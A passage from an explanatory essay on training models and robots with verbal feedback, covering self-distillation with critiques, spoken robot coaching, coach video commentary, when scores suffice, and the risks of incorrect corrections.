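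The method also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. SDPO had only a small advantage over training on a score for the smallest Qwen3 model, and it did worse for the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. The smallest Qwen3 model did better when the researchers combined the two signals, with most of the weight on the score. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the same combination did slightly worse than SDPO alone.

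### Answering the learner's own steps

A developer who has another model write the comments can choose what they contain, whereas error messages come from a program. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student. In one version, the teacher saw a complete reference solution. In the other, a larger model, QwQ-32B, went through the student's solution step by step. It copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the first wrong one, keeping as close to the student's approach as it could.

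The student got an average of 35.8% of its answers right after training with the step-by-step critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with a score alone. The critique's 5-point lead over the reference solution is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers reported each method's best result during training. Both methods beat the score alone throughout training, but by the end their lead was closer to 8 points.

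The token-by-token numbers support their explanation better than the test does. A reference solution usually differs from the student's in approach and notation. In one example, the student's answer was entirely correct, but the teacher that had seen the reference gave lower probabilities to nearly all of it. Training would have pushed the student away from a good solution because of its style. With the critique, the probabilities rose for the correct steps and fell sharply just after the error.

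When the critic wrote only "This step is correct," the teacher's probabilities for that step went down. Kara and Ersoy think copying the step into the comment keeps its probabilities up, because language models tend to continue a passage the way it continued earlier in the prompt. A human student would find it tedious to have a tutor read back every correct line. The general advice to respond to the learner's own work seems to apply to both students and models, but the best wording for each is very different.

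Correcting agents raises a problem of timing, because an action can look reasonable until its effects appear. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher sees the result of the student's action and then reassesses that action's tokens. The student can learn from failed actions this way, and when it is in use it doesn't need access to an action's result before taking it.

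### Talking a robot through a task

People who coach robots usually want to speak while the robot is working. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, made this possible by dividing the robot's control between two networks. The upper network takes in camera images and produces a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", which the lower network turns into movements. If a person says "move a bit to the left", that sentence temporarily replaces the upper network's instruction, and the robot follows it immediately. The system saves the images with the sentence, and later fine-tunes the upper network to give the same instruction in similar situations.

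The robot packed bags, scooped trail mix and cleaned sweets off a plate. Live corrections raised its success rate from 15% to 50%, and after fine-tuning on the corrections it reached 45% without anyone speaking. These seem to be the largest gains, since the average over the three tasks was about 20%. The lower network did not change, so the corrections could only teach the robot when to use movements it already had. Spoken rules had a similar limit in stone toolmaking.

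Shi and colleagues also had to keep the robot from learning the mistakes. A recording of someone fixing an error shows the error first, and a robot that imitates the whole recording may learn to make the error before fixing it. When people recorded the original demonstrations, they pressed one foot pedal to signal a new step and another to signal a correction. The researchers could then cut out whatever came just before each correction.

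The robotics company Physical Intelligence later used spoken-style guidance in a robot that tidies unfamiliar homes. *π0.5* (2025) describes how experts directed the robot through household tasks one command at a time, such as "pick up the pillow". These commands were demonstrations rather than corrections, and they made up only about 11% of the examples that taught the mobile robot to choose its next step. The robot did significantly worse when the researchers left them out. The full version also did better than a human expert who chose the commands live. One likely reason they mattered is that the experts gave them while the robot was moving by itself, so they covered the awkward situations it got into.

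Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a clearer case of coaching. The company asked its newer robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. The robot made several false starts and completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several coached attempts, the company fine-tuned the part of the system that chooses instructions, and the robot could then do the task alone. Nobody had to guide its arms by remote control. The robot had some relevant experience, including two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and web data had probably taught it what an air fryer is. Coaching worked because the robot could already carry out each step once somebody named it.

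### Coaches who comment on video

A coach who watches a recording can pause it and think about what to say. Coaches and teachers commented this way for *Ego-Exo4D* (2024), a large collection by Meta and a group of universities of videos of people playing football, climbing, cooking, dancing and repairing bicycles. Their spoken comments describe what each person did well or badly and how to improve. *ExpertAF* used the collection to train a system that takes a video of someone playing football or basketball or climbing a wall, generates written feedback, and shows a corrected version of the movement.

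Researchers mostly judge such systems by how closely their comments match what a coach said, or by asking people which comments they prefer. The people in the original videos did not practise with the coaches' comments, so there is no way to tell from the collection which comments would have helped them. A system trained on it may learn to sound like a coach and repeat the habits that made the physics tutors ineffective. To find out whether the generated feedback helps, researchers would have to give it to learners and test them later without it.

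### When is a number enough?

R1-Zero became very good at mathematics from scores alone, so verbal feedback is not always necessary. A score can also be more objective than a comment, since it measures what the developer wants and doesn't depend on anyone's theory of what went wrong.

But a pass or a fail carries little information when one of them is rare. If a model passes one attempt in a thousand, the average information per attempt is

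−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits,

so it takes about 90 attempts to get a single bit. A comment that identifies one wrong step among 32 equally likely ones carries five bits at once.

Hübotter and colleagues tested problems so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving one within 64 attempts. The model can't learn from a score before its first success, but it can learn from error messages, which still differ from one failure to the next. By training on them, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as it needed when it just kept trying. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses the same situation and adds a written reflection and a collection of notes to what the teacher sees.

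Developers can also score each step separately. Kara and Ersoy cite earlier studies in which this worked better in mathematics than scoring only the final answer. Such scores can show where the mistake is, but not what to do instead, and somebody has to produce them. Verbal corrections therefore have the clearest advantage when success is rare, when each attempt is expensive, as it is for a robot, or when the learner needs to know something that no test measures, such as how a customer wants a shirt folded.

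Robotics also shows why developers combine corrections with practice. Physical Intelligence notes that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely every time. Its Recap method adds corrections and then lets the robot improve through practice. A coach can describe the next step in a few words, but would struggle to explain the small adjustments that make a movement fast and reliable.

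### When the correction is wrong

The comment "Don't include n" was arguably a mistake. The question asked for all numbers from 1 to n, which most programmers would read as including n. The model's original answer was right on that reading, but SDPO would still train it towards excluding n. SDPO doesn't check whether a comment is true. The teacher is a model following its prompt, so a confident false comment can change its probabilities as much as a true one.

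A true comment can also mislead. Suppose a technician tells a trainee "it was the board this time", though the power supply is usually at fault. A model that adjusts to this comment will be quicker to replace the board next time, and only further cases can correct the impression. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that, with this family of methods, moving a student towards a teacher that scores higher on average doesn't always improve the student, and training can settle on a worse strategy than the best available. The paper proposes a different training penalty under which a step towards a better teacher improves the student, under certain assumptions.

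Errors can also build up when the teacher changes along with the student. When Hübotter and colleagues always used the latest weights for the teacher, training eventually broke down, and the best score was 36.1%. A fixed teacher led to a score of 48.8%, and a slowly changing teacher led to about 50%.

Most of these experiments used feedback that was likely to be right. The error messages came from running the code, and Kara and Ersoy kept only problems that the critic could solve. People are less reliable. A robot's owner may give a bad instruction, and a system like the one Shi and colleagues built would carry it out and save it as an example to learn from. A developer can reduce this risk by scoring the model's attempts and rejecting comments that don't lead to better ones. Researchers could measure the risk by making a small share of the comments false and seeing how much worse the model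 gets, as Baines and colleagues did with bad examples.
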